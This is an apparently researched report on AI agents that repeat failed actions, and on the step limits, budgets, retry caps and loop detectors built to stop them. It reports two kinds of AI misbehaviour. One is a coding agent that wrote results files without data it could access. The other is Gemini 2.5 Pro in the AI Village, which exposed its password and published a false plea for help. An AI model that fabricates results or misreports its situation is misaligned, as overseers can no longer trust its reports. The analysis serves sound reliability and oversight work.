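*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha and colleagues, describes a related effect called self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make errors when its context contains its own past errors. When the researchers limited Gemma 3 12B's context to its most recent turns, it performed much better and kept going for longer. Asking models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect and used more tokens.

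This appears to contradict Gumaan's result, in which forgetting a failure made repetition worse. The tasks probably explain the difference. In the self-conditioning experiment, the model did not need distant steps to carry out the current one, so forgetting them did no harm. An agent that has to retry a failed upload needs its history, because the record of the failure is its only evidence that the request was wrong.

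Self-conditioning also predicts more errors of any kind, not specifically a repeat of the same error. Gumaan tested this by putting a different failed call into the context. Most of the increase in the original call's probability disappeared, even though the context still contained a failure. For small models, then, the exact call in the context matters much more than the fact that it failed. Self-conditioning would better explain an agent that leaves one loop and soon makes a new mistake.

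### How much does the error message matter?

In Gumaan's small models, cutting the error message down to a bare category, or expanding it to name the argument the model should have used, did not measurably change the chance that the model would repeat the failed call. Quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat more likely, because the call then appeared in the context twice.

Larger models need the error message to include the information for correcting a call, but that may not be enough. Woo and colleagues gave models errors that named the value to change. Qwen3-8B corrected the call in 2% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 23%. When the researchers added an instruction to call the tool again with the corrected value, both models did so every time. The models could evidently make the correction, but the original error usually did not prompt them to make it.

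The same researchers tested a coding agent on six small projects in which a data service refused access. Without guidance, the agent sent an average of 7.7 requests per run with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with Qwen3-32B. It still wrote a results file in a third of the Qwen3-8B runs and half of the Qwen3-32B runs, and it must have made up the results. The accounting agent posed the same danger of made-up results. When the software added a new message saying that neither retrying nor changing the arguments would help, the coding agent made only one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs.

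Such guidance depends on the software identifying the error correctly. On a public benchmark called ToolMaze, the researchers' rules attached the right guidance to 30% of errors, the wrong guidance to 4% and none to the rest. In every wrong case, the guidance was to retry a permanent failure.

Better error messages can't prevent every loop. In the Wikipedia game, models looped even though there were no error messages to misread and they had a complete list of the pages they had visited.

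### Does training reward persistence?

Companies often train agents by rewarding them for finished tasks. If giving up earns no reward and another attempt carries no penalty, training could teach a model to keep trying. None of these experiments tested that directly, and their results are mixed.

In the first experiment by Woo and colleagues, five of the six models retried too rarely after transient errors, when retrying is right. They repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and Qwen3-8B never did. If training had made models persistent in general, they should have retried more often. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which retried 98% of the time after transient errors and stopped only 2% of the time after errors it could not fix. It seems to have had a strong tendency to call tools regardless of the error message. Llama models also had the highest repeat rates in MIRAGE-Bench, which suggests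 a cause in how Meta trained them, though not necessarily a reward for persistence. However, Llama 3.3 70B usually did stop when it should.

Training can also reduce repetition. In MIRAGE-Bench, DeepSeek-reasoner, which was trained to reason at length before answering, repeated the failed action half as often as DeepSeek-chat, although both results are incomplete. Ziomek and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on the Wikipedia game by rewarding it whenever it picked the link closest to the target. Its success on easy games rose from 22.5% to 67.5%, but it still won none of the hard ones. The reward covered one move at a time, so the training gave it no practice at getting out of a loop.

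A direct test of whether rewards cause this repetition would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, some of them impossible. One copy would be rewarded only for finishing a task, and the other also for correctly reporting that a task cannot be done. If the first copy then repeated hopeless actions for longer, the difference in rewards would be the cause.

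## A scan of 6,549 agent projects for loops without a limit

A fixed limit in ordinary code will end a loop, whatever makes the model repeat itself, as long as a programmer has put the limit in the right place. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit in 47 of the projects.

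The paper calls this fault an infinite agentic loop, and it has three conditions. The code must have a path from the output of a model or tool back to another call. Each pass must use resources or add to stored data, such as the model's context. And the repeated path must lack an effective bound, which is a fixed limit that ends the loop whatever the model decides. The fault exists if the loop could run forever, even if it has never run.

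An ordinary agent loop meets the first two conditions by design, so whether it counts as a fault depends on the bound.

### How the scanner works

The scanner, IAL-Scan, reads a project's code without running it. It has to look for more than the commands programmers use to write loops, because these projects rely on frameworks, ready-made libraries that run much of the agent loop. A programmer may register a tool in one file and leave the framework to call it when the model outputs a request for it. Or the programmer may list a workflow's steps and which step follows which, creating a loop just by having the last step lead back to the first.

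IAL-Scan therefore first translates each project into a common list of facts: the model and tool calls, the changes to stored data, the conditions for continuing or leaving a loop, and any limits. It supports eight frameworks and only Python projects. When the researchers switched off the part that handles the frameworks' conventions, the number of reports rose from 74 to 276, but those reports included only 61 of the 68 confirmed faults.

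The scanner then turns these facts into a graph, with arrows from each step to whatever can happen next. For the failing upload to the document store, the arrows would run from the model call to the upload, then to the error in the context, and back to the model call. The scanner looks for groups of steps in which every step can lead to every other, since only these can repeat. It drops loops that are usually harmless, such as code that reads a long list page by page.

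For each remaining loop, the scanner identifies what decides whether it continues and looks for a bound on that path. This produced 340 suspected faults in 264 projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reviewed the relevant code and removed the suspects it judged bounded or irrelevant, which left 74. Two of the researchers read each of these and confirmed 68, a precision of 91.9%. The other six had a limit, such as a default of three iterations, that was hard to trace in the code.

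### Retries, empty replies and other loops

Unlimited retries were the largest class of confirmed faults, though only just.

| What repeats without a limit | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| Tool calls that the model keeps requesting | 16 |
| Conversations between several agents | 14 |
| Steps in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that set the agent going again | 7 |
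| Delegation to other agents, or rounds of evaluation | 5 |

In LiteRAG, a planner requests a plan from a language model and tries to convert the reply into a form the program can use. If the conversion fails, the program discards the error and repeats the request. It also repeats the request if the conversion works but it rejects the plan. The loop ends only when the program accepts a plan, and there is no limit on tries, time or tokens.

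Code like this can work for months. If 5% of replies were unreadable and the failures were independent, five in a row would happen about once in three million requests (0.05^5). But a particular question might lead the model to write plans that the program can never read. Every try would then fail, and the loop would run until someone stopped the program or the model provider refused further requests. Hou and colleagues assume that an attacker could cause this with a suitable document or request, without access to the code.

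In the second example, NVIDIA's ai-virtual-assistant checks whether the model's reply contains a tool call or usable text. If it has neither, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again. The prompt changes a little each time, but nothing limits the number of tries. The context window wouldn't end the loop soon either. If each failure adds about ten tokens, a 200,000-token window would fit 20,000 empty replies.

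### Exits and limits that leave the loop open

A third project, bisheng, has a loop with an obvious exit. Its code calls a model from Moonshot, a Chinese AI company. If the model's reply includes a web search request, the code adds the exchange to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request, which would presumably happen after a few searches.

Hou and colleagues don't count this exit as a bound, because it depends on the model's output. A bound is needed most when the model has gone wrong, but a model stuck on one search keeps outputting the same request, so the loop never reaches the exit. A loop that ends only when a tool succeeds also never exits if the tool stays broken. The model's output controlled when the loop ended in 26 of the 68 faults, and a tool's results controlled the retries in 28.

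This is a strict standard. By default, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on Claude also lets the loop run until the model finishes. Anthropic considers that fine for well-defined tasks but recommends a budget for agents in real use. The scanner doesn't cover this toolkit, but the comparison suggests that "failure", the word Hou and colleagues use for their 68 cases, is rather strong. Most of these cases are probably programs that work normally but have no protection if something breaks.

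A limit can also be in the wrong place. For example, a writing agent might be allowed at most ten steps per draft, while a second agent judges each draft and sends back the poor ones. Each rejection gives the writer another ten steps, so after 100 rejections it may have taken 1,000 steps without exceeding its limit. Only a cap on rejections, or on the total for the whole run, would cover the outer loop. Anthropic's toolkit has a milder version of this problem. If a user's message is waiting when the agent reaches its step limit, the toolkit restarts the step count for that message, but the spending total carries over.

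A framework's limit can also fail to stop a loop. LangGraph, a framework for building workflows, limits the number of steps in a run. NVIDIA's loop appears to sit inside a single step, so LangGraph would count one step however many times the program called the model. This may partly explain why LangGraph projects account for 23 of the 68 faults even though LangGraph has a default limit. But the default might stop some of these loops, in which case the count is too high.

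### What the count leaves out

The 47 affected projects make up 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share could be higher. To look for missed faults, the researchers had Codex and GPT-5.5 search the 264 projects that contained suspects. The researchers read the 239 places that only these searches had flagged and found seven more real faults. IAL-Scan therefore found at most 91% of the faults in those projects (68 of the 75 known), and probably less, because Codex ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects and the GPT-5.5 search covered only 12,958 of 34,634 files. The researchers did not check the other 6,285 projects for missed faults.

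The filtering step may have lost some faults as well. When the researchers repeated it on the same 340 suspects, GPT-5.5 kept 64 of the 68 confirmed faults in one rerun and 60 in the other. Other models did worse, and GPT-5.4 mini kept only 41.

A scan of code also can't measure how often these loops run away in use. Hou and colleagues didn't run any of the projects, and a retry loop without a limit may never need more than two tries if the service it calls is reliable. Their sample consists of public GitHub projects with at least one star (a user's bookmark), so companies' private agents may have better or worse limits.

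The scan excludes by design loops that make no progress but stay within a limit, because recognizing them depends on the meaning of each action, not on the structure of the code. For example, the scanner would normally pass an agent limited to 50 upload attempts, even if the agent would waste all 50 on an upload that can't succeed.

### Limits on steps, time and money

The simplest bound is a step limit. LangChain's LangGraph limits each run to 25 "super-steps" by default in the JavaScript version, and LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives the same number for Python. A super-step is one round of work, which may contain several tool calls at once. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer called nirgi reported a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching a limit of 50. Someone explained in a forum reply that each model call counts as one super-step,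 and so does each round of tool calls. The run had therefore used only about 33 to 35 super-steps.

By the same count, the default of 25 allows about 12 model calls, each followed by a round of tools. That is very little for a long coding task, but it still allows 48 identical uploads if the code around the tool makes four attempts each time.

Other frameworks have different defaults. Koog's *maxAgentIterations* gives a default of 50 iterations. An earlier version of OpenAI's Agents SDK had a limit of 10 turns, according to a copy of the manual published by Tessl. OpenAI's *Running agents* says that a run exceeding the limit ends with an error. Anthropic sets no default limit on turns or spending. Docker's *Budget*, the manual page for a tool that runs agents, describes caps on money, tokens and time that are all off unless the developer sets them.

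| Framework | What it can limit | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Super-steps | 25 | The run ends with an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | 10 in an earlier version | The run ends with an error, or with a message the developer prepared |
| Claude Agent SDK | Turns and spending | No limit | The run ends with an error |
| Claude Managed Agents | Spending | No limit | The session pauses and keeps its state |
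| Docker Agent | Spending, tokens and working time | No limit | The run ends with a message about the limit |

A time limit catches agents that take few steps but spend a long time on each. Docker counts only the time agents spend working, so a ten-minute limit doesn't run out while the user is away. However, Docker checks the limit only between turns. If a tool hangs for an hour, the limit takes effect only after that hour, so the tool also needs its own timeout. OpenAI's toolkit lets developers set one for each tool.

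A spending cap is closest to what most people want to control. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) demonstrates one for Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent on its own computers. Avilla asked an agent for a report on a software market and set a cap of 10 cents. The service paused the agent after 14 seconds of work and 11 tool calls, before it had written any of the report. The agent went over the cap, spending 12 cents, because the service checks the total only between requests to the model. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at a total cost of $1.83.

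When several agents work together, they need a shared spending cap. If ten agents each have an allowance of $5, the run can cost $50, and an agent that can start more agents can raise the total further. Docker therefore counts every agent's spending against the same budget by default once a developer sets a cap for the whole run. Anthropic also counts spending by any agents the first one starts toward the cap.

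These caps count the price of running the model, which may be only part of the bill. The accounting agent's $50,000 was in cloud charges, so a cap on model tokens might have missed much of it. Docker also leaves out any model it has no price for, such as one on a company's own server, although it shows a warning.

### Retry budgets and circuit breakers

A step limit counts every action, but a retry budget counts only repeated attempts. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends two retry budgets. One caps retries within a single run, and the other caps retries across all runs, using a total that the software keeps in a fast shared database.

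The shared total is needed because retries add up across agents, even when each agent has a modest limit. If 200 agents use the same document store and each may retry five times, an outage can produce 1,000 extra requests while the store is recovering. With a shared total of 100, the software refuses every retry after the first 100, even from agents that have not used their own five.

AWS calls this shared control a circuit breaker, after the switch that cuts the power when a circuit carries too much current. The usual software version blocks all requests to a service, including first attempts, after a set number of failures. After a waiting period, it lets one test request through, and if that succeeds, normal traffic resumes. Agents can still do work that doesn't need the blocked service in the meantime.

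When agents share a retry budget, one agent with a wrong field name could use up the retries that others need for a real outage. AWS addresses this by sorting errors first, so that persistent ones take nothing from the budget, though the sorting would probably miss a bare "Upload failed" message. The software also has to recognise retries, which is harder when the model writes each request anew.

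AWS advises developers to switch to another method or send the problem to a person when the retries run out, rather than just ending the run. It also recommends logging every recovery attempt with the number of retries and the outcome, which would let that person see what the agent had already tried.

### What a hard limit costs

A hard limit can stop useful work as well as a loop. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, the help page for the error that appears at the step limit, warns that complex workflows may reach the default limit naturally. It advises developers to check for an endless cycle or, if the workflow is complex, to raise the limit, and its example raises it to 1,000. But the error is the same in both cases, so a developer can mistake a loop for a long task. Raising the limit from 25 to 1,000 would then let the loop run for 40 times as many steps.

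The work already done may also be hard to recover. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, describes runs that hit the turn limit partway through a series of tool calls. The developer could not retrieve the final output or the last tool result. Catching the error and trying one more round produced the same error.

The reply to nirgi recommends separate limits on model calls and tool calls that end the run normally and keep its results. The general step limit is then only a backstop, set at five to ten times the steps the longest expected run needs. If the software also saves checkpoints, a developer can read the partial results after an error, or raise the limit and continue.

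Even when a limit ends the run cleanly, the user may not know what went wrong. OpenAI lets developers replace the turn-limit error with a prepared message, and its example is "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." If the real problem is a wrong field name, a narrower request will fail too. Docker's message includes the exact limit and the amount spent, such as $0.0312 against a limit of $0.0300. The user can then find the setting and raise it, but still won't know why the agent spent so much.

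### Halting the agent or sounding an alarm

Docker also displays each budget while the agent runs. The figure turns amber as spending approaches the cap, then red shortly before the cap ends the run. The colours help only if someone is watching, whereas the cap works even when nobody is there. A phone alert is better, but the agent keeps running until someone responds. At the accounting agent's rate of spending, a ten-minute delay would have cost about $8,300.

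Developers can set an alert far below the cap and learn of a problem earlier, because someone can check a false alarm quickly, while a cap that is too low can ruin the whole run.

When a session in Anthropic's Managed Agents reaches its spending cap, it pauses, and the service can notify a supervising program, which then raises the cap or leaves the session paused. The notification identifies the session but not the reason for the spending. To find the reason, someone has to open the session's log and check, for example, whether the last 40 tool calls were different searches or repeats of the same failed upload.

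## A coding agent that detects its own repeated calls

A person needs a few minutes to check a log for 40 identical tool calls, but a few lines of code can make the same comparison before every call. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) explains how such a check works in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal (a text window for typing commands). OpenDev's developers added the check after watching agents repeatedly call the same tool with identical arguments, for example to read a file that did not exist.

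### Fingerprints, a warning and a question

Whenever the model requests a tool call, OpenDev computes a fingerprint, a short code called an MD5 hash, from the tool's name and its arguments (the details of the request, such as a file name). Identical requests always produce the same fingerprint, and changing one character produces a different one. OpenDev keeps the 20 most recent fingerprints and counts how often each one appears.

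OpenDev counts each call's fingerprint before running the tool. When a fingerprint appears for the third time, OpenDev skips the call and adds a warning to the model's context that names the tool and suggests a different approach. If the model requests the same call again, OpenDev pauses the run and asks the user, "Agent is repeating the same action. Allow / Break?" Choosing "Allow" lets the call run once before the detector becomes active again. Choosing "Break" sends the model guidance and resets the loop without ending the run.

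With the failing upload to the document store, the first two requests would run, the third would trigger the warning and the fourth would trigger the question. The store would receive two bad uploads, or eight if the code around the tool tried each request four times, since the detector counts only the model's requests.

Bui added the pause because a model can ignore a warning but cannot continue once the software halts it. The experiments on repetition partly support this. Telling very small models not to repeat a failed call made no measurable difference, but telling a larger model that retrying was useless worked well.

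The paper's pseudocode is simpler than the description and goes straight to the pause. A programmer who copied it literally would introduce a bug, because it checks whether any of the 20 stored fingerprints appears at least three times, instead of checking only the current one. After three failed uploads, a corrected upload would also trigger the pause, because the three old fingerprints are still on the list.

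OpenDev already had a cap on steps and a counter for consecutive file reads, but Bui found both too coarse. A step cap has to be high enough for the longest legitimate task. If the cap is 200 and a loop starts at step 10, the agent can waste 190 steps. The read counter triggered sooner, but it counted every use of the same kind of tool, so reading ten different files to learn its way around a project raised the count as much as reading a single file ten times.

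### Four sequences by hand

The failing upload is the easiest case to detect because all the requests are identical. A slightly harder one is an agent that can't find a file and keeps listing two folders in turn: A, B, A, B, A. The fifth call is the third listing of folder A, so OpenDev skips it and warns the model. If the pattern continues, OpenDev warns the model about folder B on the sixth call and shows the user the question on the seventh.

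OpenDev catches this because the repeats don't have to be consecutive. In a cycle of k different calls, one of them first appears for the third time at call 2k + 1. The detector notices if the first copy is still among the last 20, so the condition is

2k + 1 ≤ 20,

which holds for cycles of up to nine calls. In a cycle of ten, every fingerprint appears exactly twice among the last 20, and the agent could go round forever without triggering anything.

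Suppose the agent searches for the missing file by name, first as "final report", then "report final", then "final report 2". All the searches come back empty, but each has a new fingerprint, so no count rises above one. This check would also have missed the agent in *ScrambleToolBench* that had a broken search tool and kept guessing new file names. It would miss an agent that generates a new idempotency key for each payment request too, because the key is one of the arguments.

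The last sequence is legitimate. An agent starts a slow job and checks on it every minute, and the replies are "20% done", "45% done", "70% done" and "finished". The requests are identical, so OpenDev would skip the third check and stop at the fourth to ask the user. If nobody is there to answer, the job finishes but the agent never receives the "finished" reply. Even with someone there, "Allow" covers only one more check, so OpenDev could ask many times during a half-hour job.

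Running tests would probably be a more common cause of false alarms for a coding agent. Fixing a bug usually involves alternating between editing a file and running the same test command. By the rule as Bui describes it, the third test run within 20 calls counts as a repeat, even if the agent has fixed something in between. Rereading a file can also be reasonable, because OpenDev replaces older tool results with short references once the context is 80% full, and the agent may have to open the file again to see its contents.

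### Comparing results as well as calls

Tests that fail in a different way after every edit are a sign that the agent is making progress. To detect this, a progress check compares the results of repeated calls as well as the requests.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, has several checks for repeated calls. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes one that warns after 10 repeats of a call and blocks after 20 only if the results are also the same, so it would never block the job that went from 20% to 70%. Another check looks for polling that never reports a change, and a third looks for two calls that alternate.

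Exact comparison can also miss a loop. If the document store returns "Upload failed at 02:14:07", the time differs in every error message, so the results never match. OpenClaw therefore ignores details such as the duration, process number and session ID when it compares the results of shell commands.

Neither method as described so far would catch the reworded search. *Module loop_detector*, the manual page for a small software package, describes a rule that would catch it by flagging a tool after five calls with different arguments but the same result. This rule can also flag an agent that is working correctly. For example, an agent that adds a licence notice to five files may receive "File saved" five times.

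| Sequence | Fingerprints of the calls only | With a comparison of results |
|---|---|---|
| The same failing upload | Caught at the third call | Caught, if the error text stays the same |
| Two folders listed in turn | Caught at the fifth call | Caught, if the contents stay the same |
| A search reworded each time | Missed | Caught only by a rule that ignores the arguments |
| Checks on a slow job | Wrongly flagged at the third call | Passed, if the reported status changes |

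A changing result doesn't always mean progress, either. A frozen job might report "running for 41 minutes", then "running for 42 minutes", and so on all night. Each result differs from the last, so comparing them would not end the wait, though a time limit would.

An undetected loop is unlikely to end by itself. According to *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, agents in a loop rarely recover, and they continue looping until they run out of time or reach the maximum output length.

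### OpenHands and Gemini CLI

OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, has a detector that is on by default and can halt the run. OpenHands' *agent stuck detector* lists five patterns:

- the same action with the same result, four or more times
- the same action followed by an error, three or more times
- three or more messages in a row from the agent without user input or progress
- two actions that alternate for six or more cycles
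- repeated errors because the context is too long

This allows more repetition than OpenDev does in the two-folder case, since six cycles means twelve calls. It would allow both the slow job and the repeated tests to continue as long as the results changed. If the job returned only "running" each time, it would halt the run at the fourth check.

OpenHands compares the agent's stated thought as well as the tool and the action, so it could miss a loop in which the thought keeps changing. The agent in MIRAGE-Bench that kept clicking a dead link gave changing reasons, so those clicks would not count as repeats under the documented rule. The detector also checks only events since the user's last message. This lets the agent start again with a clean count after a correction, but a script that automatically sends "continue" every few steps would keep resetting the count.

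Google's terminal agent, Gemini CLI, has two layers of loop detection. The first counts identical calls in a row and triggers at five. koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, part of another agent modelled on Gemini CLI, describes the same approach. According to the definitions Google (2025) published, Gemini CLI's detector stores only the most recent call and a single count, so any different call presumably restarts the count. The agent that alternates between two folders would get past this layer.

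In the second layer, a language model reads the recent history and judges whether the agent is stuck. This can catch a reworded search, but it also produced false alarms. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, reports that it flagged legitimate batch work, such as adding headers to many files. The judging model hadn't received the user's original request, so it couldn't check whether the user had asked for the repetition. Its instructions also didn't tell it to compare arguments, so edits to different files looked alike.

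The fix gave the judging model the user's request and told it to compare file paths and line numbers and to treat repeated builds and debugging as normal work. The first check now comes at turn 40 instead of turn 30, and the default interval between checks went from 3 turns to 10. Fewer checks mean fewer false alarms, but an agent that starts alternating between two folders at turn 2 can now continue for nearly 40 turns before the first check.

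*feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, by aishaneeshah, made Gemini CLI respond in two stages as well. When the software first detects a loop, it cancels the model's current response and asks the model to rethink its approach, without notifying the user of the loop. If it detects another loop, it ends the turn and reports the loop to the user. The count of detections appears to last until the user's next prompt, even if the two loops are of different kinds. Two false alarms several hours apart could therefore end a six-hour run started from a single prompt.

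| Agent | What triggers the detector | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDev | 3 identical calls among the last 20 | Warns the model, then asks the user |
| OpenHands | 4 identical actions and results, 3 identical actions with errors, or 6 cycles of alternation | Can halt the run |
| Gemini CLI | 5 identical calls in a row, or a model's judgement from turn 40 | Messages the model, then ends the turn |
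| OpenClaw (off by default) | 10 repeats of a call, or 20 with identical results | Warns, then blocks |

According to *loop_detection.go*, the coding agent Crush checks its last 10 steps and detects a loop when the same step appears more than five times. If two steps alternate, each appears exactly five times, so Crush would never detect the loop. A limit one lower would catch it.

Blocking a call does not end a loop either. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, part of a toolkit for building agents, warns developers that a model can keep requesting a blocked call forever unless another rule stops the run. OpenRouter can also run the next turn on a stronger model and then switch back to the cheap one, an option the other four lack. That might help when the agent repeats itself because it can't find a better action, but the stronger model has no more information about why the store returned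 "Upload failed".

Some developers think the best models need little or no loop detection. koda_core's developers write that Claude Code and Codex have none and "trust the model". According to OpenClaw, flagship models rarely need its main detector.

### A file that Cursor's agent kept rereading

*Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range* (YamazakiYasuhiro, 2026) describes a long session in the code editor Cursor in September 2026. The session had filled the context window, so Cursor replaced the history with a summary. Right afterward, the agent began opening the same 60 lines of a file called service.go, lines 970 to 1029, over and over. It did this dozens or perhaps hundreds of times until YamazakiYasuhiro stopped it by hand a few minutes later.

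YamazakiYasuhiro gives no figure for the bill but calls it massive. A Cursor staff member, who also suggested choosing a specific model instead of the automatic setting, confirmed that the agent had kept requesting the same read after the summary and that nothing stopped it until the user did.

It is unclear why the agent didn't use the text after reading it. The summary may have left out the file's contents, so losing the original history would explain one more read, but each new read should have put the contents back into the context. None of the calls failed, so a retry budget or an error counter would not have detected the problem.

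OpenDev's rule would have blocked the third read. Compaction would not have affected the rule, because its list of fingerprints is stored outside the context. OpenClaw has a guard for this situation, and unlike its main detector, the guard is on by default. After the context overflows and the software compacts it, the guard checks the next three tool calls and ends the run if the tool, arguments and results are identical in all three. The guard is deliberately narrow and would miss a loop that started ten calls after compaction.

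YamazakiYasuhiro concluded that Cursor had no loop detection, but an earlier complaint makes this doubtful. *How to disable loop detection?*, a forum thread about an October 2025 version, describes an agent that Cursor stopped with the message "Unrecoverable agent model looping detected." The agent was playing a puzzle game by repeatedly pressing an arrow key and taking a screenshot to see the result. Cursor's staff agreed that this was valid behaviour and said users couldn't turn the detector off. Cursor later failed to stop an agent that was stuck, perhaps because it had removed or loosened the detector by September 2026, or because the detector had never covered file reads.

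### Who notices when nobody is watching

The Cursor loop lasted only minutes because its user was at the screen. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns. If 17% of those interruptions were for slow or excessive work, as among users overall, they interrupted about 1.5% of turns for this reason. Those users could see the agent working, but when a scheduled job runs overnight, nobody will interrupt it unless something alerts them.

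The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 12% were to request missing passwords or access. Asking for access can prevent a loop in which the agent keeps sending a request that the server refuses.

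However, Anthropic lists five reasons that together cover 92% of stops, and none of them is that Claude noticed it was repeating itself. Some stops of that kind may be hidden in the broader categories, since Claude did the sorting and the categories are rough. But a stuck model can't be relied on to flag the loop, because the loop continues only as long as the model keeps choosing another call. In the Wikipedia game, models often wrote that they had already visited a page and then kept revisiting the same pages. The warning therefore has to come from ordinary code that runs whatever the model decides.

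People are also less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's service for developers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none.

One developer complained that Gemini 2.5 Pro kept calling a tool, successfully each time, and in some cases continued for 37 hours. The developer reports a bill of more than £400 for a day with 83 calls to the model, or nearly £5 a call. Nobody else has confirmed the figures. As in the Cursor case, there was no error to trigger an alert, but this time nobody was at the screen.

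A pause alone doesn't solve this. When OpenDev runs in a terminal, its question blocks the run until someone answers, so an agent that gets stuck at midnight may wait until morning. That wastes much less than looping all night, but no more work gets done until then. Gemini CLI can send a notification when a prompt needs an answer or a session ends, but its settings page lists these notifications as off by default. The same page lists loop detection as on and turns as unlimited.

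### How many alerts people will read

Alerts work only if people read them. The programmer Willison writes that "confirmation fatigue is real" when people have to click "OK" every few steps, and false alarms about loops could cause the same fatigue.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because stuck runs are rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent jobs a night and 10 of them get stuck. A detector that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 produces about 58 alerts, of which only 9 (15%) are real. If a progress check cuts the false alarm rate to 1%, there are about 19 alerts and nearly half are real. Someone on call might investigate all 19 alerts, but would probably soon stop looking if there were 58 a night.

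Letting the model try again before anyone gets an alert also helps, and both OpenDev and Gemini CLI do this. It wastes a few more calls, which is worth it for an agent that only reads files, but if the agent makes payments, the alert should come at the first sign of repetition.

When a detector is wrong too often, people turn it off. Since September 2025, Gemini CLI has responded to a detected loop by showing a dialog that lets the user disable detection for the rest of the session (Gemini CLI, 2025). This is convenient for batch work, but it removes the protection if the agent really does get stuck an hour later. OpenClaw lets users switch off only the detector that causes the trouble, and OpenRouter lets developers exempt a single tool that repeats harmlessly, so the rest of the protection stays in place.

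### What an alert should contain

OpenDev's warning to the model identifies the repeated action, but its question to the user, as Bui quotes it, does not. Someone woken by the message "Agent is repeating the same action" would still have to open the log to find out which action it was before deciding what to do.

For the upload to the document store, a useful alert might contain the following:

| Part of the alert | Example |
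|---|---|
| The repeated action | Upload of report.pdf to the document store, requested 4 times since 02:10; 2 requests sent, 2 blocked |
| The error | "Upload failed", with no reason given |
| What the agent has tried | The same request after waits of 4 and 8 seconds; no change to the field name "document" |
| The choices | Correct the request, allow one more try, skip this file and continue, or end the run |

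Someone who knows the store could read this and see the wrong field name in seconds. The third row is the most useful because it shows that the agent has already waited and that waiting didn't help, so the reader won't suggest it again. It also shows which part of the request has never changed.

The software should fill in the first two rows directly from its log. A stuck model may give a wrong account of what it did, like the agent that kept changing its reason for clicking the same link. The model's explanation can still be useful, but the alert should label it as coming from the model. The software also has to remove passwords and customer data from the arguments before sending them to someone's phone.

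The choices need to match what the person is likely to know. "Allow" and "Break" give them no place to write "the field is called file". OpenDev accepts typed messages during a run and passes them to the model at the start of its next step, so the person can send a correction, but the question doesn't offer that option. For the accounting agent with the corrupted record, the most useful button would have been one that set the record aside and continued with the rest of the ledger.

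An alert about a loop should also include the amount spent so far and whether the agent is still running. If it is, the reader has to act at once. If it has paused and saved its state, the reply can wait until morning, unless other work depends on it. In that case, the alert can state a default action, such as skipping the file at 06:00 if nobody has replied.

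## Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village: an agent stuck for weeks and talked out of it

An alert brings a person to a stuck agent, but another agent can also notice the problem and step in. For weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote in its notes that a hostile adversary was sabotaging its computer, and acted on that idea. In June 2026, a group of other AI agents persuaded it in nine minutes to drop the idea. Gemini had been repeating a whole investigation, not a single tool call, so a detector that looks for identical calls could easily have missed the loop.

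### A village with a long memory

The AI Village is a public experiment that the charity AI Digest has run since April 2025. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, and the agents talk to one another in a group chat. The staff usually set a new goal every Monday, such as organising an event or raising money. After that they mostly watch, sending perhaps one to four more messages in a week of 20 working hours. The Village began with four agents and now has more than 15.

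After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down what to remember. The agent adds this note to its memory and starts a new session with the updated memory in its context. When the memory gets too long, the agent condenses it. The memory carries over from one goal to the next, so a note from one week can still affect what the agent does months later.

This is a form of compaction in which the agent chooses what to keep. Kozobarich, an outside observer, points out in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that conclusions tend to survive the rewriting while the doubts and reasoning get lost. For example, an agent might miss a button, write "the Publish button is broken" and read that as fact the next day.

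### Two weeks of missed clicks

Gemini joined in April 2025 and soon got stuck in small ways. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) reports that in May it sent more than 40 messages in a row announcing that it would now stop using its computer, until Binksmith intervened. In June its clicks stopped registering. According to AI Digest's *Holiday*, it asked Google for help on Twitter and included its own password in the post. It then spent days investigating Firefox, switched off a graphics setting and got the browser working again. If that account is right, at least one of its early faults was real, which would have made later bug reports more believable.

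The next goal was a contest to sell merchandise online. Gemini spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped, and on 9 July it published a plea for help on a public website. Carrigan's *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs* quotes the plea, which describes Gemini's computer as "in a state of advanced, cascading failure". According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Gemini was simply clicking in the wrong place. The staff fixed its computer and talked with it until it went back to work. Binksmith's team now also instructs the Gemini models to look up the exact position of anything before clicking it.

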